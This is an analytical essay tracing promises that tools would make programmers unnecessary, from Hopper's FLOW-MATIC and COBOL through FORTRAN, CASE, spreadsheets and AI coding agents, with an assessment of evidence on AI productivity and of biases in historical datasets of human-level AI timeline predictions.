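Hopper's 1955 demonstration program had two input files, one listing stock and the other prices. It compared a product number from each. If the numbers matched, the program could price the item. If the stock number was higher, the instruction was "GO TO OPERATION 10," which would have to fetch the next price. Otherwise the program copied the item to a separate file.

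Suppose the stock file lists products 101, 103 and 104, and the price file lists 101, 102, 103 and 104. The program finds a price for all three products in stock. But suppose a clerk has swapped the last two entries in the price file, so that 104 comes before 103. When the program looks for product 103, it passes 102, reaches 104, and treats 103 as having no price, although the price is next in the file. The method only works if both files are in order, but this condition doesn't appear in any of the program's English sentences, so a manager could understand every word and still miss it.

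COBOL took much of its design from Hopper's FLOW-MATIC, although she only advised the committee that produced COBOL. Programmers could write arithmetic with verbs such as ADD and MULTIPLY instead of signs. The committee argued about whether to allow formulas, which some members thought too advanced for business users. When Sammet presented her history of the language in 1978, someone asked whether the committee had seriously believed that users couldn't handle the arithmetic signs they had learned in grade school.

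Programmers could also add optional words, often called noise words, that made a sentence read better without changing its meaning. For example, these two conditions are equivalent:

- `IF HOURS-WORKED IS GREATER THAN 40`
- `IF HOURS-WORKED GREATER 40`

The COBOL compiler ignores the words IS and THAN, but a beginner who sees them may reasonably assume that other natural phrasings will work too, and most won't. Hopper thought FLOW-MATIC was a code and not a true language, since her group could replace every English word with a French one and get the same program.

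The more important design choice was to keep descriptions of data apart from procedures. In COBOL's data division, a programmer might describe an amount of money as `PICTURE 999V99`, meaning three digits, an implied decimal point and two more digits. The procedure division then refers to that amount by name. Because the description is separate, several programs can share it. D'Agapeyeff gives the example of a file of customer accounts that one program sets up and several others update.

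Because of the separation, a sentence in the procedure division can also look complete when it isn't. With the description above, GROSS-PAY can hold at most $999.99. A program that computes pay of $1,000.00 may drop the leading digit and record zero, unless the programmer has said what to do when a number doesn't fit. A manager who reads only the sentence that calculates the pay can't see this.

### What a payroll program still has to specify

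The best-known kind of COBOL sentence looks like this:

`MULTIPLY HOURLY-RATE BY HOURS-WORKED GIVING GROSS-PAY`

Anyone can read it. Suppose an employee earns $2.37 an hour and worked 43.5 hours last week. The product is $103.095, which is not an amount anyone can pay, and may not be what the company owes. Before the program can run a real payroll, someone has to decide at least the following:

- **Overtime.** If hours beyond 40 in a week earn time and a half, the employee is due $107.2425. If overtime starts after eight hours in a day, the program needs the hours for each day.
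- **Rounding.** COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED, so $103.095 becomes $103.09 and not $103.10. The order of the steps matters as well. Rounding the overtime rate from $3.555 to $3.56 before multiplying gives $107.26, while rounding only at the end gives $107.24.
- **Missing records.** An employee may have no time card, or a time card may carry a number that matches no employee. The program could pay nothing, repeat last week's pay, or stop and print a warning.
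- **Mid-month changes.** If a raise takes effect on the 16th and the company pays monthly, one total for the month's hours is no longer enough. The program needs the hours before and after that date, so the description of the data has to change too. Someone also has to decide which rate applies to overtime in the week of the raise.

Real payrolls were more complicated. Hopper mentions that UNIVAC I handled the entire payroll for U.S. Steel, including group incentive pay. With group incentives, a worker's pay depends partly on what the whole group produces, so the program also needs rules for people who join late, change groups or fall ill.

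Writing the calculation as G = R × H would leave all these questions open. The payroll manager probably knows the answers better than a programmer does, which is a good reason to involve the manager. But a payroll office can settle odd cases as they come up, often by asking someone, while a program needs a rule for each case in advance. People find it hard to list all the cases in a job they do mostly from habit. In 1952 Hopper said she could make a computer do anything she could "completely define." Defining the task completely is usually the hard part of programming, whatever the notation.

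This argument can be taken too far, because notation had been a real obstacle. Hopper's colleagues used to copy pieces of machine code by hand from one program into another and adjust the addresses by addition, and they constantly made mistakes at both steps. Compilers eliminated that work. The computer scientist Richard Clippinger pointed out, in another article reproduced by HOPL, that some business languages let a programmer ask for a sorted file without explaining how to sort it.

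A task like sorting has one correct result, and the programmer doesn't mind how the computer gets there. But two companies can want different results from an overtime rule, and a compiler has no basis for choosing between them. Clippinger described a group within COBOL's parent organization that wanted people to define a business problem without working out a solution. The group hoped compilers might invent the procedure in restricted cases, but Clippinger thought it clear that no method would do so in general. Even with such a method, someone would still have had to define the problem.

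### Who wrote COBOL

By 1970 COBOL was the most widely used programming language in the world, but professional programmers, not managers, still wrote the programs. Programmers soon adopted abbreviated names for data, which saved typing but made the programs harder for managers to read.

COBOL's wide use is weak evidence that people found it easy. The Defense Department announced that it would not buy or lease computers that lacked COBOL, so manufacturers had to supply it regardless of what their customers thought of its English-like wording.

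The early compilers were also slow, which made it harder for beginners to learn. A US Navy evaluation in 1962 found that they translated between 3 and 11 statements a minute, so a 500-statement program took between 45 minutes and almost three hours to compile. A novice learning by trial and error would have had time for only a few attempts a day. By mid-1964 the fastest compilers translated 1,000 statements a minute, but the slowest still translated only 11.

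The claim about reading has some support. The US Air Force based its own English-like language, AIMACO, on FLOW-MATIC. John Jones wrote in 1960 that the project had made "at least some progress" in showing that English could help operating managers and programmers communicate. He was describing his own organization's project and gave no measurements in that account. Later critics of COBOL found that individual sentences were readable but whole programs were often very hard to follow, as one would expect from the stock and payroll examples.

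COBOL did not reduce the number of programmers either. That number rose steeply during the 1960s and 1970s. Katz had already noticed in 1959 that the number of computers was growing much faster than the supply of people to program them. Hopper also noted that the Mark I computer of the 1940s did three additions a second and UNIVAC I did 3,000, so machines got through programs far faster than people could write them. With programmers in such short supply, cheaper programming mostly led organizations to order more programs. By 1981 a single company, Travelers Insurance, had 40 million lines of code to maintain.

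Estimates of how much COBOL exists are poor. The research firm Gartner put the total at 200 billion lines in 1997 and said they ran 80% of all business programs. If a programmer finishes 10,000 lines a year, which is generous, 200 billion lines would take 20 million years of work, or over half a million people writing nothing but new COBOL from 1960 to 1997. The figure must either include many copies of the same programs or be much too high. O'Reilly says only that governments, banks and other businesses still have "billions of lines," which is vaguer but easier to believe.

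O'Reilly also notes that an outcry over the shortage of COBOL programmers returns about every five years, most recently when a surge in unemployment claims overloaded state governments' systems. COBOL's English words haven't solved this problem, because a programmer who wants to change an old program safely has to know why the original programmers made particular choices, such as storing years as two digits to save space on punched cards. They also have to know how businesses handle money. For example, most modern languages store fractions in binary by default, which can't represent ten cents exactly, and the small errors add up over many transactions.

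### What COBOL achieved

COBOL did well on the Pentagon meeting's main aim, portability. History of Information's *Grace Hopper and Colleagues Introduce COBOL* recounts that nearly the same COBOL program ran on RCA and Remington Rand computers on 6 and 7 December 1960. But compilers continued to interpret parts of the language differently. In the late 1960s the Navy brought Hopper back to work on this problem, and her group wrote programs that tested whether a compiler followed the standard.

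Keeping programs working as COBOL changed was harder. In 1981 a Travelers vice-president threatened to sue the committee revising COBOL, because existing programs would not have worked under the proposed standard. He called the company's earlier program conversions a complete waste of its programmers' time.

COBOL also let more people program, which is the fairest reading of the promise to novices. New programmers no longer had to learn the machine code of one computer and start again when their employer replaced it. Mannikko credits the language with simplifying training in this way. D'Agapeyeff's complaint is compatible with this, since COBOL could be hard to learn and still be much easier than machine code. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the English words. FORTRAN, a language for scientific work that used mathematical notation, also freed programmers from machine code, and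 COBOL's designers never tested their wording on beginners.

COBOL's history also includes a few forecasts with dates. The Pentagon meeting gave the committee three months, until September 1959, to specify an interim language. Betty Holberton, a committee member, called this "gross optimism." The committee finished in December, taking about twice as long as planned. In June 1960, an anonymous commentator made the opposite mistake, writing that COBOL was unlikely to be around by the end of the decade.

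## Did later tools make programmers unnecessary?

COBOL's designers wanted more people to be able to program, and some other toolmakers promised that coding would largely disappear. No tool from the 1950s to the 1990s made programmers unnecessary, though several took over work programmers had done, and the spreadsheet let many people manage without a programmer. AI now writes most of the code at some companies, but the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code.

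### FORTRAN

Five years before work on COBOL began, IBM (1954) described a system that would turn mathematical formulas into machine code, and claimed that it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging." By coding, IBM meant writing out the machine's instructions after someone had worked out a method, so people would still have to choose the method.

IBM backed the claim with a calculation. Out of every dollar spent on an average problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis, more than 25 on staff to code and debug, about 25 on machine time for debugging, and about 25 on running the finished program. Without coding and debugging, the problem would cost less than half as much. The saving in time would be larger, because those steps usually took more than three-quarters of the time from start to finish.

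Programmers still had to debug, because a compiler can translate a formula perfectly without detecting that the programmer chose the wrong one. But IBM was roughly right about productivity. Its figures imply that a problem would take less than a quarter of the time, and the computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain.

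Much of this gain came from shorter programs. IBM estimated that a hand-coded program contained 5 to 20 times as many characters as the same program in FORTRAN. The consultant Roger Clarke notes that, according to commentators, programmers wrote about as many lines a day in the newer languages as in the old ones, but finished more because each line did more. They also needed less skill. In a primer for FORTRAN users, IBM made the milder and fair claim that the system would relieve programmers of much "clerical" work.

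### Fourth-generation languages, CASE and no-code

*Application development without programmers*, by the technology writer James Martin (1982, though some references give 1981), states the boldest version of the promise in its title. The book promoted what he called fourth-generation languages, in which the user states the result and the system works out the steps. For example, a sales manager might ask for all customers who owe more than $1,000, sorted by region. To get the same list in COBOL, a programmer would have to write instructions to open the file, read each record, compare the balance, sort the matches and print them.

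Martin claimed less in his preface than in his title. In the extract that Willison reproduces in *Application development without programmers*, Martin wrote that "a new wave is crashing in" and would bring a major change for everyone from the data-processing manager to the junior programmer. He expected programmers to resist "fundamental changes in the nature of one's job," which implies that he thought they would still have jobs.

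Green (1984), in *Productivity in the Forth Generation*, interviewed people at six organizations that had done very well with these languages and reported severalfold productivity gains. Because Green set out to study success stories, the interviews show that large gains were possible but are weak evidence of what a typical buyer could expect. The languages remained in use for database and report work, where a short request can describe the whole job. Even there, someone still has to decide what the request means, such as whether a customer who disputes an invoice "owes" the money.

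Computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, became popular later in the 1980s. A designer drew diagrams of a system, the CASE tool checked them for consistency, and the more ambitious products generated code from them. This was a form of "automatic programming," a phrase then almost 40 years old. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who called the phrase a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. That seems right for CASE, since a diagram of a payroll program still has to show what the program does when time cards are missing.

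Brooks was also sceptical of diagrams. Engineers can design a chip by drawing it because a chip is flat and layered and the drawing resembles it, but a program has no such shape. One diagram can show the order of its steps, another the movement of its data and a third its timing, but they become unreadable when laid on top of each other. Brooks remarked that in practice programmers drew their flowcharts after writing the program.

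No-code tools, which became popular in the 2010s, were named for the promise that people could build software without programming. A user assembles an application from ready-made forms and rules, such as "send any expense claim over $500 to the employee's manager." An office worker can build this in an afternoon, and it may be all a small office needs. But when the manager submits a claim of her own, or an employee splits a $900 dinner into two claims, the user has to add conditions and exceptions, much as a programmer would.

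### The spreadsheet and the software package

Brooks called spreadsheets and simple database programs "dramatic exceptions" to his view that software packages had changed little. By 1986, people routinely used them for jobs that would once have required a custom COBOL program. Many of these users couldn't write a conventional program but were adept at solving new problems, so Martin's title fairly described what they were doing.

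A spreadsheet formula is an instruction to a computer, yet spreadsheets succeeded with people who would never have learned COBOL. One likely reason is that the person who knows the rules also enters them. A shop owner who wants to know whether she can afford another assistant types in a wage, looks at the effect on her profit and tries another wage. She doesn't have to explain her business to anyone, and she doesn't have to foresee every case, since she will be there to notice when a number looks wrong. This approach works less well for a payroll that has to run for 5,000 people without anyone watching.

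Ready-made software also replaced a great deal of programming. In the 1950s and 1960s, many studies found that companies would not use standard packages for payroll because their requirements were too specialized. By the 1980s such packages were selling widely. Brooks thought this was because computers had become far cheaper, and that neither the packages nor the requirements had changed much. A company that paid $2 million for a machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. A company with a $50,000 machine couldn't afford that, so it adapted its payroll procedures to the package.

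Programmers still had to answer the questions about overtime and rounding, but one team could now answer them for thousands of customers. Brooks wrote that using *n* copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. A forecaster in 1960 who looked only at how fast people could write programs would have missed this gain.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into the essential and the accidental. The essential difficulties lie in specifying, designing and testing the ideas that make up a program. The accidental ones come from expressing those ideas in a form a machine can run. In a payroll program, deciding how to round overtime pay is essential, while remembering to type ROUNDED is accidental. Brooks argued that the great advances of the past, such as high-level languages, had removed accidental difficulties, leaving fewer for later tools to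 remove.

He concluded that no single development would by itself bring a tenfold improvement within a decade in productivity, reliability or simplicity. If a tool makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a project takes twelve months and coding takes four of them. A tool that makes coding instant leaves eight months of work, so the project goes 12/8 = 1.5 times as fast. A tool that makes coding ten times faster speeds up the project almost as much, by a factor of about 1.43. For instant coding to make the whole project ten times as fast, coding would have to take up nine-tenths of the original time.

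The same formula explains why FORTRAN did so well, since coding and debugging took over three-quarters of the time, according to IBM's figures. Later languages had much less of that time left to remove.

Brooks believed that by 1986 conceptual work took most of the time, but he did not measure the fraction, and this is the weak point of his argument. His formula also treats coding and conceptual work as separate, though his own advice suggests they aren't. He recommended building quick prototypes because he thought clients could not specify a program completely until they had tried some versions of it. If a prototype takes an hour instead of a month, the client finds out much sooner what she wants, so faster coding speeds up some of the conceptual work too.

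Brooks expected little from AI, which at the time mostly meant expert systems. He thought these could help by suggesting tests or likely causes of a bug. Generating a program from a description of the problem already worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and experts know which method suits which case. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how this could extend to ordinary software. Large language models now write working programs from plain descriptions in a wide range of fields, so he was wrong about what was possible. But they arrived more than thirty years later, and his forecast covered only a decade.

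### Will AI write 90% of the code?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much shorter-term forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reproduces Business Insider's account, in which Amodei expected AI to be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, or by March 2026.

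The forecast was wrong about software as a whole. After the first deadline, the news site The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but in January Fortune (2026) gave a similar range of about 20% to 40% for most businesses outside Anthropic.

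Some people read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopted this charitable reading seven months after the forecast and still doubted that it had come true. Fortune judged it largely true of Anthropic by January 2026, but its main example was a single product, Claude Cowork, which Claude had almost entirely written. Fortune also overstated the forecast's window as six to nine months, which makes the forecast look less wrong. In the same month, Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that the head of Anthropic's coding tool had written no code for over two months.

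Anthropic's later company-wide figure is less dramatic. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 that the share was well over 30%, counting suggestions that engineers had accepted. Both companies sell AI and calculated these figures themselves.

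The share of code written by AI depends on how "written by AI" is defined. Suppose a model drafts a 100-line change and a programmer rewrites 30 of the lines. AI wrote 70% of that code measured by lines, and 100% measured by changes that AI drafted.

Better evidence comes from a company that sells customer-support software. He, Agarwal and colleagues obtained its records for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) under an agreement that kept the company anonymous, and it took no part in the analysis. Its developers submit work as pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone should check before merging. The share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing before mid-2025 to about 90% in April 2026. By that measure, Amodei's forecast was about seven months too early, which is longer than its whole lead time, even at a company that was unusually enthusiastic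 about AI tools and set no limits on spending on them.

Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two." That margin is reasonable for a forecast years ahead but too wide for one about the next six months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the safer claim that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

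### Does more code mean more software?

We can infer little about output from AI's 90% share of the code. If a programmer used to write 100 lines a day and AI now writes 90 of them, output is the same. If the programmer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900, AI's share is also 90%, but there is ten times as much code, some of which may be padding.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. METR (2026) estimated a factor of about 2.8 if all code is treated alike, and between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It said even the lower range might be too high, because AI code may take more than twice as many lines to do the same thing, and much of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much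 as ordinary code.

Randomized trials avoid this problem by measuring how long a given task takes. Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a realistic task in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). Those with AI tools finished about 21% faster, though the margin of error was wide.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial on developers' own work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

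The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. These developers also knew their projects very well and had to meet very high standards, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. These limits less easily explain the gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and how fast they were measured to work, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own speedup.

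METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

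He and colleagues could follow developers for longer. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

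Some of that rise would have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use. But developers weren't assigned AI at random, and two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

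The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The larger difficulty was reviewing the work, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where the estimate could be due to chance.

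In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

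| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to human work at the later stages. They model each stage with a formula for inputs that are poor substitutes for each other. If A is the input from AI, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, their estimate gives

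output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, with equal weights chosen for illustration, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited A raises it by only 26%. This limit is lower than the one in Brooks's formula, under which eliminating the time spent on half of the work doubles the speed. It is lower because the calculation holds human effort at the later stage fixed, whereas a developer who saves time on coding could spend some of it on reviewing.

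Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software, because a team that publishes a new version every month could put three times as much into each one without changing the count. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, while total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be helping more.

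### What happened to programmers' jobs

US labour statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, from software developers, who also design the software. The number of programmers fell sharply between 2000 and 2023, while developers came to outnumber them by more than ten to one. Changes in job titles explain part of this, but it is roughly what one would expect if tools kept removing accidental work and demand for the essential work kept growing.

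Those figures are too early to show the effect of coding agents. A little evidence comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per active developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people submitting them must have grown by about half. Some of those people may have been existing staff who started to write code, and one growing company can't represent the industry.

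Whether higher productivity reduces employment depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of 1.46, the price falls in proportion, and each 1% fall in price raises demand by about *e*%. Employment then changes by a factor of 1.46^(e − 1). If *e* is 1.5, the number of jobs rises by 21%. If it is 0.5, the number falls by 17%. Demand grew fast enough to add jobs in COBOL's early decades, but it may not in the future.

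### Can AI take over specification and testing?

The best argument that this time is different is that AI can do some of what Brooks called the essential part of programming, as well as the accidental part. Earlier tools translated what a programmer had already decided. A coding agent can take a short description of a task, choose a design, write the program, run tests and fix what fails. If someone asks for a payroll program, it can also point out that the description doesn't mention missing time cards, and suggest the usual rule.

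He and colleagues found some evidence for this. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that reversed earlier changes did not rise, though one would expect it to if the reviews had been worthless and more faulty code had got through. The company's managers also increased their output by about 86% when they adopted AI, the largest gain of any group. But they work at a software company and many presumably knew how to program already, so their situation differs from that of the payroll manager who writes her own programs.

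The evidence on testing is less reassuring than it looks, because reversals are a crude measure. Code can be hard to maintain or wrong in rare cases for years before anyone reverses it. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes an AI author makes. The company may have found a good substitute for human reviewers, or it may just be taking more risk, and its records don't yet show which.

Specification is harder to hand over completely, because someone still has to tell the agent which overtime rule the company wants. But that may take only a sentence, and such decisions may be a small part of the work Brooks counted as essential.

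If so, his formula implies that the modest gains so far are weak evidence against large ones later, because most of the speedup comes from eliminating the last part of the work. Eliminating a third of the work makes the job only 1.5 times as fast, but eliminating two-thirds makes it three times as fast, and eliminating 95% makes it twenty times as fast.

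## Do collections of past predictions show a bias towards early dates?

People remember Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980 partly because it was so wrong. Famous misses can't show whether forecasters usually name dates that are too early, because people forget most of the duller forecasts. For a fairer sample, researchers have collected as many predictions of human-level AI as they could find. These collections are good evidence that the founders of the field named dates that were much too early. The evidence about later forecasters is weaker than it looks, because until human-level AI exists, a predicted date can be proved too early but not too late.

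### The 95 dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala took their 95 dates from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found these by searching the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many were arguments without a date, such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies.

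Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. One of the seven was Armstrong's own. He writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that he guessed 2207 in 2007 and no longer stood by it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* puts the average of the 95 dates at 2040. Without Armstrong's guess it would be almost two years earlier, so the median, 2030, is a better summary.

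When forecasts disagree this much, many must be wrong by decades, whatever the true date is. But some may be too early and others too late, so the middle of the group could still be about right.

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The cynical explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work sound important, but too distant for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career.

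An honest forecaster could also keep saying "twenty years." AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that some reasonable beliefs about AI look the same after time has passed. For example, if someone thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, they should give it about a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. If it doesn't arrive, the chance for the next twenty years is again about 50%. After enough decades without human-level AI, they should start doubting the 3.4%, but the repetition alone is not evidence of bad faith.

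### Do people expect AI just before they die?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data, but according to her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every one of them.

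Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, generalized her observation in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He proposed a "Maes-Garreau law", named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. Under this law, most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the "singularity," the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. About half of the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100.

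The law requires most predictions to fit, but only half did, even with a generous assumed lifespan of 100 years. A 40-year-old who expected the singularity in 55 years would count in the law's favor.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter claim, that people predict dates close to their own expected death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. In only 12 (22%) did the predicted date fall within five years before or after the expected death.

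AI Impacts also used an edited version of the data to test whether people chose dates near the end of their lives. If they did, a 70-year-old would name a much nearer date than a 30-year-old, so lead times would fall steeply with age. The correlation between age and lead time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The Maes-Garreau law is probably false for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it may still hold for copying minds into computers, since that would save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would. This could explain why Maes found such a strong pattern, but nobody can check this explanation without her data.

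### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts had almost identical lead times, which suggested that knowledge of AI didn't help people predict it. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had almost certainly misread their spreadsheet.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One of its eight columns for how the forecaster had reached the prediction was "expert authority." This label apparently covered experts who gave a gut feeling without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts said. It left out experts who used a model or an argument. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers as in the paper's comparison. Sotala agreed that the comparison must have used this label.

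As a result, Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Grace thought the label was somewhat related to expertise, since only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group. But the relationship was too weak for the comparison to be much evidence about experts.

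Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by type of work. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work specifically on human-level AI. The first two columns of figures are Armstrong's, and the last gives AI Impacts' median for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead | Median date since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
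| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

In the corrected data, AGI researchers and futurists tend to name early dates, and people outside these fields name much later ones. However, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse." The medians for futurists and for others are based on only six predictions each, and those for the two groups of researchers are based on 13 and 16.

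The corrected figures don't show whether experts predict better than other people. We would need to know when human-level AI arrives to judge that.

### Why no forecast has yet been too late

Fifteen of the 95 dates had already passed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, and all fifteen were too early. Censoring guaranteed this result even if forecasters had no bias, because human-level AI had not yet arrived and only dates that had passed could be checked.

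Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2040, and that in 2000 a thousand people named dates spaced evenly between 2010 and 2070. Their average is 2040, so they were right as a group. But in 2026 we would know only that more than a quarter of them had been wrong, all by guessing too early. The half who named dates after 2040 could still seem right.

Censoring also makes failed forecasts look hastier than they were. AI Impacts illustrates this with an example in which the mix of forecasts stays the same over time. In each of the years below, one forecaster expects human-level AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30.

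| Year of forecast | Dates named | Dates due by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, 2000, 2010 | 1990, 2000, 2010 |
| 1990 | 2000, 2010, 2020 | 2000, 2010 |
| 2000 | 2010, 2020, 2030 | 2010 |
| 2010 | 2020, 2030, 2040 | None |

By 2010, six of the twelve forecasts have fallen due. Three of them had a lead time of 10 years, two had 20 and one had 30, so their mean lead time is

(3 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 6 ≈ 16.7 years.

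The mean for all twelve forecasts is 20 years, and the mean for the six still open is 23.3. Nothing about the forecasters had changed, but someone comparing the failed forecasts with the open ones might conclude that they had learned to allow more time.

Armstrong and Sotala found an "uncanny similarity" between the lead times of the fifteen failed predictions and those of the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. AI Impacts replies that if forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter lead times than the rest.

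For the failed forecasts in the example to match the whole set, there would have to be nine forecasts made in 2010 instead of three, with six for 2020, three for 2030 and none for 2040. A real similarity between the failed forecasts and the whole set would therefore mean that recent forecasters had come to prefer shorter lead times. The similarity Armstrong and Sotala reported is probably very weak evidence of this, because they judged it by eye from fifteen predictions.

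AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000. The share of forecasters who expected human-level AI within a given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two groups, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and how many years away it placed human-level AI was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so even a real change in forecasting habits over the decades might not show up.

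A better way to deal with censoring is to start with everyone who made a forecast in a given period and count how many of their dates have passed. This works best for old forecasts, because most of them have reached their predicted dates.

### Which forecasts end up in a collection

A collection can also be biased by who makes predictions and which ones the collectors find. The 95 dates are a small part of the predictions that exist. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites AI Impacts' count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018. AI Impacts also had to clean the 95, which included duplicates, predictions about other things, and whole surveys entered as one person's forecast. After these corrections and a few additions, 65 remained.

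Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The collectors were working for MIRI, one of whose founders was active on those mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. If the collectors had known more people in machine learning, they might have found quite different forecasts. People who have discussed AI together for years also tend to share assumptions, so the futurists' 18 forecasts are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones.

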